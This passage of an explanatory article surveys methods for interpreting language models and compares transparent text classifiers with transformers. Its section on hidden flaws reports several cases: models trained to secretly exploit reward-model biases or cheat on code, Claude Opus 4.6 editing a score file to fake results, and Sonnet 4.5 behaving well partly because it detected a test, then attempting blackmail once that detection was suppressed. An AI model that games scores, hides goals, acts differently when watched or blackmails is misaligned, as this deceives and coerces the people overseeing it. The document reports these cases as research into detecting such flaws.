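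They found a similar difference between real language models. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should answer "Mary". Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia family. Sun and Toneva's measure averaged 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Knowing the circuit in one transformer may therefore do little to explain another that gives the same answers. Rudin and colleagues similarly found that equally accurate transparent models for loan applications relied on different inputs.

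A more serious problem is that, even within a single model, several algorithms can fit the same circuit and several circuits can fit the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva cite Méloux and colleagues (2025) for this result and add that the field has no precise definition of a valid interpretation. A rule list doesn't have this problem, because its rules are the procedure the software follows. Intervention experiments rule out many wrong explanations of a transformer, but the remaining explanations may still predict different behavior on untested prompts.

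### Comparisons with simpler methods

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to detect a chosen concept from a model's internal activity. To build one for sarcasm, researchers collect sarcastic and sincere texts, run the model on them and train the classifier on the resulting vectors. Training a probe takes much less computation than training an autoencoder with millions of features, but the researchers have to know in advance which concept to look for.

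In 2025, probes and other simple baselines matched or beat sparse autoencoders in a Google DeepMind report and on a benchmark called AxBench. Ameisen and colleagues also list poor classification and steering (changing a model's output by strengthening or weakening a feature) among the known weaknesses of autoencoders. If the features were the concepts a model uses, they should have been good at both.

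Researchers have also found features in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A random network can pass some of the patterns in its input text on to the autoencoder. A feature that responds only to passages about Texas is therefore not enough to show that the model learned to represent Texas.

The intervention experiments provide a partial answer. Replacing the Texas features with those for California made Haiku answer "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the features influenced its choice. Autoencoders and transcoders may also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, an advantage that a comparison with probes can miss. Lindsey and colleagues argue that researchers should judge such a method as they would a microscope, by the discoveries it makes possible.

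Ameisen and colleagues hope to fix some of the problems with better methods, such as autoencoders that arrange features from general to specific, and replacements for attention layers. Other researchers train networks to have simpler circuits.

Others now want to judge interpretability methods by whether they improve results on a practical task, such as detecting deception, compared with alternatives that take fewer resources. This would keep researchers from being misled by features that merely look convincing. Critics worry that it will drive out work that teaches people how a model functions but doesn't immediately improve a score. Conversely, a probe might detect deception very reliably without showing how the model produces it, just as highlighting punctuation, in Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical example, would help people spot errors without explaining them.

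### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a simpler way to read a model's internal activity. The lens shows which words the activity at a given point tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text.

The method starts with a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the model's final vector would change if a number in an earlier layer changed slightly. For example, if raising an earlier number by 0.01 raises a final number by 0.03, that entry in the table is 3. The researchers calculate these tables for 1,000 prompts, at many positions in each, and average them to get a matrix J for each layer. The lens then converts the activity h at that layer into a probability for every token:

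lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here W_U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final vector into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient attribution uses similar rates of change for a single text. The average over many texts is meant to show what the activity generally disposes the model to produce, regardless of the text.

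Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to the correct ones for China.

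These patterns make up only a small part of the model's activity. The researchers took vectors that represent concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and split each into a part readable with the lens and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. But when the model had to think of an item in a category and name it, replacing the readable part with another item's put that item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was replaced.

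Removing the most active of these patterns reduced the model's accuracy on multi-step questions, nearly to zero in the most severe version, but had almost no effect on sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. The lens seems to explain most about reasoning that a linear model can't do, and least about the classification tasks that transparent learners often perform, such as telling a positive review from a negative one.

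A model can also use information without relying on the representation of it that the lens reads. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that representation while Sonnet read a Spanish passage, Sonnet said the passage was in French but, when asked to continue it, still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who read "French" in the lens would have wrongly predicted the language of the continuation.

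The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model with hidden instructions, appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. For example, it can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating that the spider has eight legs. At some positions, the researchers couldn't make sense of the words.

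The paper compares these patterns with a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts selected information to many of its parts. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several close similarities with the human version. The usefulness of the lens as an explanation doesn't depend on this comparison. *J-Space: Yet Another LLM Mind Reader?* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, points out that researchers have announced many ways of reading a language model's mind in recent years.

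Some other methods train a second language model to describe the first one's activity in sentences or answer questions about it. Sentences can express relations between concepts that a list of words can't. But the second model is also a black box, so nobody can tell which part of the activity led to its description. It may also add plausible details that aren't in the activity. A user would then have a post hoc explanation that is no easier to check than the first model's own account of its reasons.

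### Finding hidden flaws

Tracing can sometimes show that a model's stated reasoning is false. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated this. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's written steps led to those instead. But the graph couldn't show why the model used the suggestion, because that depended on attention.

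Researchers have also tested these methods on models that other researchers had deliberately given flaws. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score responses during training, and to keep this secret. For example, it adds a verse about the task to the end of a poem because it has learned that reward models give such poems higher scores. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all of 100 short conversations with the model, but in only one when they presented the same messages without the conversation format.

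Suppressing this feature and several related ones reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, 42% of the model's responses had included advice to call the emergency services, and 56% had included advice to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. The features clearly contributed to the behaviour, although the researchers already knew about the hidden goal when they looked for these features.

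The Jacobian lens gave similar results on the same model. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's responses, even to ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden goal. An auditor who didn't know about the goal would still have had to pick out these two words from others such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot". In another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" in response to ordinary programming requests.

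Tests on models without implanted flaws are more relevant to everyday use. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false figures. The edit was already visible in the transcript, so the lens mainly added evidence about the internal processing behind it.

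The best example of a hidden flaw comes from a test in which Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that a manager planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and in 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and related words, it did so in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Its good behaviour had depended partly on signs that the situation wasn't real, which nobody could have established from its answers alone.

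The researchers don't claim that a clean reading from the lens would show that a model is safe. Sonnet could continue a Spanish passage without using the patterns that the lens reads, and a model that had practised a harmful behaviour often enough might also be able to carry it out without using them.

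## Building neural language models that are easier to read

Researchers who explain a finished transformer have to work with whatever structure training produced. Others constrain the network before training so that less needs interpreting afterwards. Like Rudin, they prefer transparency that is built into the model, and they believe a deep network for language can have some of it, as her own image classifier did. None of their designs makes the whole network readable, so whether each one is worth its drawbacks depends on what it reveals.

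### Passing information through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts that a network's information must pass through before the network gives an output. In a classifier of film reviews, the concepts might include "strong acting" and "confusing plot". The network calculates a strength for each concept, and a linear layer multiplies each strength by a weight and adds up the results, just as the four-word classifier did with word counts. A user can see which concepts determined the label, but not how the network calculated the strength of each concept.

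Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built classifiers like this from RoBERTa-base, a transformer with about 125 million weights. Their method has five steps:

1. Ask ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class. For one set of film reviews, it produced 208.
2. Score how well each concept fits each training text, using a separate model that turns sentences into vectors and compares them.
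3. Correct the scores by setting a concept's score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
4. Train the transformer and the concept layer to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. Train the linear layer to predict the class from the concept strengths, with a penalty that limits how many weights it uses.

The resulting classifiers were about as accurate as the same transformer trained in the ordinary way:

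| Dataset | Ordinary transformer | Bottleneck without step 3 | Bottleneck with step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| News topics (AG News) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

Training took about as long as it did for the ordinary transformer, and scoring the concepts took another 1.6 hours on the largest datasets.

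Step 3 recovers nearly all the lost accuracy, but it seems to do so partly by changing what the concepts mean. Suppose a negative review says "The acting is superb, but nothing else works." Step 2 may give this review a high score for "strong acting". If ChatGPT listed that concept under positive reviews, step 3 changes the score to zero, so the network learns that the review does not praise the acting. The concept's strength then partly measures whether the whole review is favourable.

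This is an example of leakage, in which a concept carries information beyond what its name describes. Leakage can also happen without any correction, because the strength of a concept is a number rather than a yes or no. If the network slightly raises the score for "strong acting" whenever a review mentions an award, the award's effect on the label will look like an effect of the acting. In the worst case, the layers before the bottleneck already determine the label, and the concepts only make the prediction look reasonable.

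To test whether the explanations were faithful, Sun and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well a concept matched the texts that activated it most. In another task, people compared the explanations of two models. The ratings were about 1.5 times as high as those for earlier methods. But the reviews that most activate "strong acting" will probably be favourable ones that praise the acting, whether or not the concept also responds to general approval. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the ratings measure plausibility more than faithfulness. Testing the concept on negative reviews that praise the acting would be more informative.

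The bottleneck still has an advantage over a probe applied to an ordinary transformer. A probe can detect praise for the acting even if the transformer doesn't use it to predict the label, whereas the bottleneck's linear layer calculates the label only from the concept strengths. If someone sets the weight on "strong acting" to zero, they can calculate exactly how the scores will change, but they can't be sure they know everything they have removed.

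### Steerling and the concepts nobody named

A classifier can work with a few hundred concepts, but a model that writes about any subject needs far more. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced an 8-billion-weight language model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and claimed that the model was the first interpretable one able to trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

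The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how it works. Software first tagged millions of documents, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens with them. Between the transformer and its output layer, Guide Labs then added a concept module that splits the score of every possible token y into a sum:

ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

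Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the residual, the part that no concept accounts for. For example, the score for "goal" might be 5.0, the sum of 3.0 from "football", 0.5 from "sports journalism", 1.0 from an unnamed concept and a residual of 0.5. The split is exact because the model computes the score by adding these numbers.

Testing a word's influence by deleting it is also more reliable in Steerling than in an ordinary transformer, because Steerling was trained on text with gaps. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens.

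Steerling only finds training texts that it represents in a similar way to its output, and the Steerling report says these are not necessarily the texts that influenced the output. In a nearest-neighbour learner, by contrast, the stored examples it finds determine the answer.

The module has three parts: the named concepts, a set of unknown concepts that the model forms for itself, and the residual. The claim in Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts" therefore also needs qualifying. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of concepts that the model had never been trained to learn, including British spelling and broken Unicode characters. People had to find and name these afterwards, as they do with the features of a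 sparse autoencoder. In the example of "goal", the two named concepts contribute 3.5 of the total score of 5.0, so the built-in explanation covers 70% of it.

The module contains only 4% of Steerling's weights. The transformer that computes how strongly "football" is present is no easier to read than any other, and the report acknowledges that its kind of interpretability doesn't extend to every neuron or attention head.

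Guide Labs says Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This doesn't show how the concepts affect performance, because the models differ in many other ways. In a better comparison, Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept module, across more than a thousandfold range of computing power. The module made the models slightly worse, but the difference did not grow with scale.

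All these results come from Guide Labs. Its software package, when first released, let people run Steerling but did not include the training code. Outsiders could therefore check whether suppressing a concept changed the text, but could not easily repeat the comparison that shows how little the concepts reduce performance.

One outside critic, the pseudonymous LessWrong user simulus, likens the concept module in *Steerling-8B* to a sparse autoencoder placed just before the output layer. In a short comment in *simulus shortform*, simulus warns that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The exact sum answers part of this objection, since removing the contribution of "football" must change the score. But the label could still be wrong or incomplete. The company's report makes the same distinction, with the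 example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. Simulus did not test the model, so the evidence that Steerling's concept names are accurate still comes from Guide Labs' own measurements.

### Keeping most weights at zero

A concept bottleneck does not explain the part of the network before it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to simplify the whole calculation by training transformers in which up to 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero. After each training step, the software keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer.

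A weight of zero means there is no connection, so when most weights are zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. This discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons. The zeros also restrict the rotations that make an ordinary transformer's weights meaningless, because rotating the vectors would usually turn many zeros into other numbers and exceed the limit on nonzero weights.

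Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained the models on Python code, typically with eight layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. The models also included a table that adds a score for each possible next token based only on the last token. This table is in effect a small n-gram model, so the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow each other.

To find out whether sparsity made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They fixed every part outside the circuit at its average activity, so those parts could not respond to the text. At the same level of task performance, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicted code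 equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, which shows that the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark.

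Unlike the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, this circuit shows why the model attends to one position rather than another, and it applies to the whole task instead of a single prompt.

Another circuit let the researchers predict the model's mistakes. When a Python list contains other lists, the model has to decide whether to close one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages these detections over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of only 0.05, so the model wrongly closes only one.

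Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried longer lists, and the complete model made this mistake. They also made it close too many brackets by putting unmatched ones in a comment before the list. Longer lists caused the same mistake in ordinary transformers of similar ability. Because the explanation predicted new errors, it is much more convincing than one that people merely find plausible.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because AI chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers. The researchers expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones, and they have struggled to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability.

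Much remains unexplained even in small models. It took about a day's work to explain each of three circuits, which were chosen because they looked simple. The parts of the bracket circuit have hundreds of other connections to the rest of the network, and many parts still do more than one job. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues accept that stronger models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, as 1a3orn would expect.

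A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined these models one weight at a time and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary transformers. Because the zeros need no explanation, the study concludes that a large share of all the weights in a sparse model can be explained. This brings the model closer to being decomposable, but doesn't make it simulatable.

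Sparse models might also help to explain ordinary ones. In an early experiment, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activity into that of an ordinary four-layer transformer. They replaced the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark with its signal for a single one. When they translated this change into the ordinary transformer, it became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A sparse model used this way is another post hoc method, and someone has to check that the two models work alike.

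### Sending information through prototypes

The Prototype Transformer requires much less compute than weight sparsity because it replaces only the attention layers. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues presented it in *Prototype Transformer* (2026) at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Earlier networks had also used prototypes for text. In *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (2021), each prototype is a training example that a user can read directly, and the network classifies a text by its similarity to these examples. The Prototype Transformer's prototypes are learned vectors, so people have to work out what they stand for.

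Each layer has 32 prototypes, and each prototype controls a channel that carries information forward through the text. The model compares every token's vector with the prototypes and divides its information among the channels according to how well they match. Channel k stores a weighted average of what it has received:

PM_k = Σ β_k^(i−j) w_k(x_j) V(x_j) / Σ β_k^(i−j) w_k(x_j)

The sums run over all positions j before the current position i. w_k(x_j) is the share of token j that goes to channel k, V(x_j) is the information the token contributes, and β_k, a number between 0 and 1, determines how quickly information in the channel decays. If a channel's half-life is five tokens, a word ten tokens back counts a quarter as much as it would without decay. The model then compares the current token with the same prototypes to determine how much to read from each channel.

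A channel that received information about both women and the weather would blur the two by averaging them. This encourages each channel to specialise, although nobody chooses its specialty. One prototype responded to words such as "women" and "girls", and another to school stories.

The largest version had 12 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, so it probably had tens of millions of weights. Yordanov and colleagues compared it with a Llama-style transformer of the same depth and width, using a dataset of about 250 million tokens.

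| Measure | Transformer | Prototype Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 25.8 | 29.5 |
| Average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks | 71.6 | 67.6 |
| Rating of generated text by a language model | 975 | 1021 |

The Prototype Transformer was worse on the first two measures and better on the third. Smaller versions also made poor use of long texts. Increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens slightly lowered the ordinary transformer's perplexity but raised the Prototype Transformer's from 80.7 to 83.0.

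To measure how readable the prototypes were, Yordanov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the ten passages that activated each one most and asked it to identify their themes. They did the same for the ordinary transformer's attention heads and for two sets of features from a sparse autoencoder trained on that transformer, one of the most active features and one of the most variable. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how clearly the main theme stood out, the prototypes averaged 6.5, the better set of autoencoder features 5.9, the attention heads 5.0 and random passages 3.2. The comparison favoured the autoencoder because it included every prototype but only selected autoencoder features.

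This is a modest advantage over a post hoc method, and it depends on another language model's judgement. The average prototype also had nearly four unrelated themes, so calling a prototype "female" leaves out much of what activates it.

The researchers also tested the prototypes' effects by disabling them. In a sentence about inequality in sport, the model gave "women" a probability of 3.2%. Blocking the "female" channel reduced this by about a sixth, to 2.7%, and hardly affected how well the model predicted the rest of the sentence. Blocking the "male" channel raised the probability of "women" by about a sixth. The prototypes influence related words, but the effect is small compared with that of replacing Haiku's features for Texas, which changed its output from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

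The effects of blocking a prototype can also be hard to predict from what it responds to. Yordanov and colleagues trained the model three times from different random starting points, and each time one prototype came to represent COVID. In one of these models, blocking that prototype lowered the probability of "COVID" by 22% in a sentence about rehabilitation but raised it by 27% in one about hospitals.

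The feed-forward networks are the same as in an ordinary transformer, and the information inside each channel is still an unlabelled vector. A user can see that the model read a word from the "female" channel without knowing what information about the word that channel carried. Yordanov and colleagues say that people should treat the names as approximations.

### Turning a trained network into a program

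A more radical approach uses the network only to discover a method, then writes that method out as a program and discards the network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Opening the AI Black Box* with a system called MIPS. They trained small recurrent networks, which read input one item at a time and update a memory, on 62 simple algorithmic tasks. MIPS then looked for a small number of distinct states in each network's memory, recorded how each input changed them, and searched for a formula that gave the same results.

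Adding two binary numbers shows why this can work. A network that reads the digits from right to left only has to store whether to carry a 1. Its memory may consist of many numbers, but if they always settle near one of two patterns, software can label the patterns 0 and 1. The two digits and the carry each have two possible values, so there are only eight cases to record. The whole method fits in two lines: the output digit is the remainder when the sum of all three is divided by 2, and the new carry is 1 if the sum is at least 2.

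MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. For those tasks, the explanation can replace the network, as Rudin said a perfectly faithful explanation would. GPT-4 solved 30 tasks when asked to write the programs, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) made the conversion easier in *Learning Transformer Programs* by restricting a transformer from the start so that software can turn it into code after training. Both approaches work best when a short program exists. A network that adds binary numbers needs two memory states, while a language model must track the subject, the tone, the people mentioned and much else. Even if software could transcribe such a model exactly, the program might be as long as the list of weights it replaced.

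## Accuracy of transparent learners in classifying text

Sorting texts into a few classes takes much less knowledge than writing them. An email filter only has to distinguish spam from other mail, and a hospital may only need to find the records that mention an allergy. If transparent learners can match transformers at any language task, it will probably be classification. The two main candidates among transparent learners are linear models and Tsetlin machines.

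### How a Tsetlin machine classifies a text

Each word in a Tsetlin machine's vocabulary gives two literals, "the word is present" and "the word is absent". A clause matches a text only if all the literals it joins are true, and only matching clauses vote. A class's score for a text X is the number of votes for it minus the number against:

f(X) = Σ C⁺(X) − Σ C⁻(X)

where each C is 1 if the clause matches and 0 if it doesn't. If there is only one class to detect, the text belongs to it when the score is above zero. Many later versions also give each clause a whole-number weight, so that some votes count more than others.

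The table shows how six invented clauses for the class "positive" would vote on the review "The acting was good, not bad at all."

| Clause | Votes | Matches | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| good AND acting | for | yes | +1 |
| good AND NOT boring | for | yes | +1 |
| wonderful AND NOT dull | for | no | 0 |
| bad AND NOT funny | against | yes | −1 |
| dull AND NOT wonderful | against | no | 0 |
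| boring | against | no | 0 |
| Score | | | +1 |

The machine classifies the review as positive, and the three matching clauses are the complete explanation. A linear model would give "good" the same weight in every review, whereas the second clause counts "good" only if the review doesn't also contain "boring".

### How the machine learns its clauses

Every clause in a Tsetlin machine has one automaton for each literal. *Using the Tsetlin Machine to Learn Human-Interpretable Rules for High-Accuracy Text Categorization* describes a machine for film reviews with 10,000 clauses and a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which gives 10,000 literals. Training it therefore requires 100 million automata, although the finished model contains only the literals they include.

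An automaton has 2N numbered states. It excludes its literal in states 1 to N and includes it in states N + 1 to 2N. If N is 100, state 1 is a firm exclusion, state 200 is a firm inclusion, and states 100 and 101 lie on either side of the border. Training goes through the labelled texts one at a time and moves the automata by one state at a time, using two kinds of feedback. For a clause that votes for a class, they work like this:

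- **Type I feedback** applies when the text belongs to the class. If the clause matches the text, each literal that is true of the text moves towards inclusion with probability (s − 1)/s, and each literal that is false moves towards exclusion with probability 1/s. If the clause doesn't match, every literal moves towards exclusion with probability 1/s.
- **Type II feedback** applies when the text doesn't belong to the class but the clause matches it anyway. Every excluded literal that is false of the text moves towards inclusion. Once one of them crosses the border, the clause no longer matches.

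For a clause that votes against the class, the two kinds swap roles. The developer sets s to a value greater than 1. If s is 10, the probabilities are 90% and 10%, so a matching clause quickly adds more of the text's words, while a clause that doesn't match slowly loses literals until it matches more texts.

The 2018 paper follows one clause through training on hospital records. The clause votes for "allergy" and at first contains only the word "reacts". The automaton for "Voltaren", a painkiller, is in state 100. A record of an allergic patient contains "reacts to Voltaren", so Type I feedback moves that automaton to state 101 and the clause becomes "reacts AND Voltaren". Later, the clause wrongly matches a record without an allergy that contains both words and "not". The literal "NOT 'not'" (the word "not" is absent) is false for this record and its automaton is also in state 100, so Type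 II feedback adds it to the clause, which becomes "reacts AND Voltaren AND NOT 'not'".

Another rule keeps the clauses from all learning the same common pattern. The developer sets a target T for the score f, which is limited to the range from −T to T. A clause receives Type I feedback with probability (T − f)/2T and Type II feedback with probability (T + f)/2T. For example, if T is 25 and a text in the class scores 15, each clause has a 20% chance of Type I feedback. At a score of 25 the chance is zero, so clauses stop adapting to texts that the machine already handles well.

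All these steps are simple enough to log, so a developer who logged them could find the exact hospital record that added "not" to the clause.

### Negation and word order

The finished allergy clause correctly excludes "does not react to Voltaren". A linear model could only give "not" a negative weight, which would lower the score of every record that contains the word. But the clause checks for "not" anywhere in the record, so it fails to match a record such as "Reacts to Voltaren. Does not smoke", and the machine misses the allergy unless another clause detects it.

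Word order is a harder problem. The review "The acting was bad, not good at all" contains the same words as the one in the table, so it matches the same clauses and gets the same score of +1. A linear model on a bag of words would also give the two reviews identical scores.

Adding the phrases "not bad" and "not good" to the vocabulary would separate them, but most phrases are too rare to learn from. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a set of financial news sentences, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data occurred only once. One example is too few to estimate a reliable weight, and a phrase that never occurs in training gets no useful weight.

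### Tsetlin machines against neural networks

The 2018 paper compared the Tsetlin machine with other learners on three datasets. The figures below are F-measures, which combine the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. A support vector machine fits the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin, and its linear form also has one weight per word.

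| Dataset | Clauses | Tsetlin machine | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Best neural network tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, four topics | 1,600 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 97.1 |
| IMDb film reviews | 10,000 | 89.1 | 88.5 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
| Hospital records | 500 | 69.3 | 63.7 | 69.6 | 67.2 |

The best linear model was within one percentage point of the Tsetlin machine's accuracy on every dataset, so the rules added little accuracy. The neural networks in the comparison were also fairly basic. Other researchers' networks had already reached 94% to 96% accuracy on IMDb, according to the paper itself.

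BERT, which Google released in 2018, set a higher standard of accuracy. It is a transformer that learns by filling in missing words in a large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of their own task. In *Drop Clause*, Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2021) tried to catch up with BERT by randomly switching off clauses, usually 75% of them, in each pass through the training data. The remaining clauses then have to learn patterns that the missing ones would otherwise have covered.

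| Dataset | Clauses | Ordinary Tsetlin machine | With dropped clauses | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 10,000 | 87.2% | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| Reuters news, 8 topics (R8) | 3,000 | 96.2% | 98.9% | 96.0% |
| Reuters news, 52 topics (R52) | 3,000 | 89.1% | 92.8% | 89.7% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 5,000 | 75.1% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Types of question (TREC) | 5,000 | 88.1% | 90.5% | 95.6% |

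Some of the models in this comparison did suspiciously badly. A support vector machine with default settings got 52.2% on the short film reviews, where guessing would get about 50%. In *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025), a tuned support vector machine reached a macro-F1 of 75.9 on a film-review dataset of the same size, and BERT scored 87.7. (Macro-F1 is usually close to accuracy when two classes are equally common.) The near tie between the Tsetlin machine and BERT on short reviews therefore seems to come from a poorly trained BERT. The news results are more believable, although other papers report about 94% for BERT on the 52 topics, which would put it ahead.

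### Shorter clauses

A Tsetlin machine's clauses can also become too long to understand. *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* (Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues, 2023) limits the number of literals in each clause. If a clause exceeds the limit, Type I feedback treats it as if it hadn't matched, so the feedback can only push literals out. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of literals per clause in brackets.

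| Limit | IMDb | TREC | R8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 literal | 81.6% (1.08) | 91.8% (1.05) | 95.1% (1.09) |
| 32 literals | 85.7% (2.76) | 93.2% (1.12) | 95.3% (1.41) |
| 64 literals | 87.7% (4.05) | 90.6% (1.16) | 95.1% (1.70) |
| None | 84.2% (27.02) | 85.8% (96.24) | 95.8% (21.84) |

On IMDb and TREC, the machine became easier to read and more accurate, which supports Rudin's view that there isn't always a trade-off between the two. The average number of literals can be well below the limit because the feedback removes literals that don't help.

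The first row also shows how much the rules contribute. A clause with one literal is a vote for or against a word, so a machine made of such clauses is essentially a linear model. On the Reuters news, it scores less than a point lower than a machine with clauses of unlimited length. On film reviews, allowing longer clauses adds six points, probably because opinions depend more on the surrounding words than topics do. Short clauses can still be numerous, and the machines for TREC and R8 had 8,000 clauses each.

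### Linear models against large language models

Cunha and colleagues compared three traditional learners with four small transformers and five large language models on 22 datasets. They fine-tuned every transformer on the labelled texts. They scored each model by macro-F1, the average of its F-measures for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The table shows some of the datasets, with the average number of words per text.

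| Dataset | Words per text | Linear support vector machine | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 96 | 89.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Scientific abstracts, 11 topics | 201 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| AG News, 4 topics | 37 | 91.8 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| Yelp reviews, 2 classes | 132 | 94.8 | 97.9 | 99.4 |
| Web pages, 7 types | 209 | 70.7 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Film reviews (SST2), 2 classes | 19 | 78.9 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
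| Film reviews (SST1), 5 classes | 19 | 34.8 | 53.8 | 58.7 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 10 | 68.8 | 95.5 | 96.1 |

On newsgroup posts and one set of scientific abstracts, which are long and full of specialised words, the linear model scored slightly higher than RoBERTa and less than a point below Llama. On single sentences from film reviews, it made about six times as many mistakes as Llama, if macro-F1 is read as accuracy. A short sentence may have only one word that expresses an opinion, and whether that word follows "not" or "hardly" can decide the label. In a Yelp review of 132 words, the writer usually repeats the opinion several times, so misreading one phrase matters less.

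According to the benchmark's summary, large language models beat the traditional methods by about 7% on average. The individual scores suggest a larger difference. Llama 3.1 leads the linear support vector machine by an average of 11 points across the 22 datasets, with average leads of 10 points on the 11 ordinary topic datasets and 15 on the 8 sentiment datasets. RoBERTa, a much smaller transformer, leads the support vector machine by an average of 8 points across all 22, which is most of Llama 3.1's advantage.

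Part of the difference may come from how the researchers prepared the text. On TREC, Abeyrathna and colleagues' machine reached 91.8% with barely more than one word per clause, whereas the linear model scored 68.8 in this benchmark. The measures differ, but a bag of words can evidently do better on these questions than the linear model's score suggests. However, an 8-billion-weight Llama from 2024 poorly represents large language models in late 2026. A newer model might extend the lead on the five-class film reviews, but it would have little left to gain on SST2 or Yelp.

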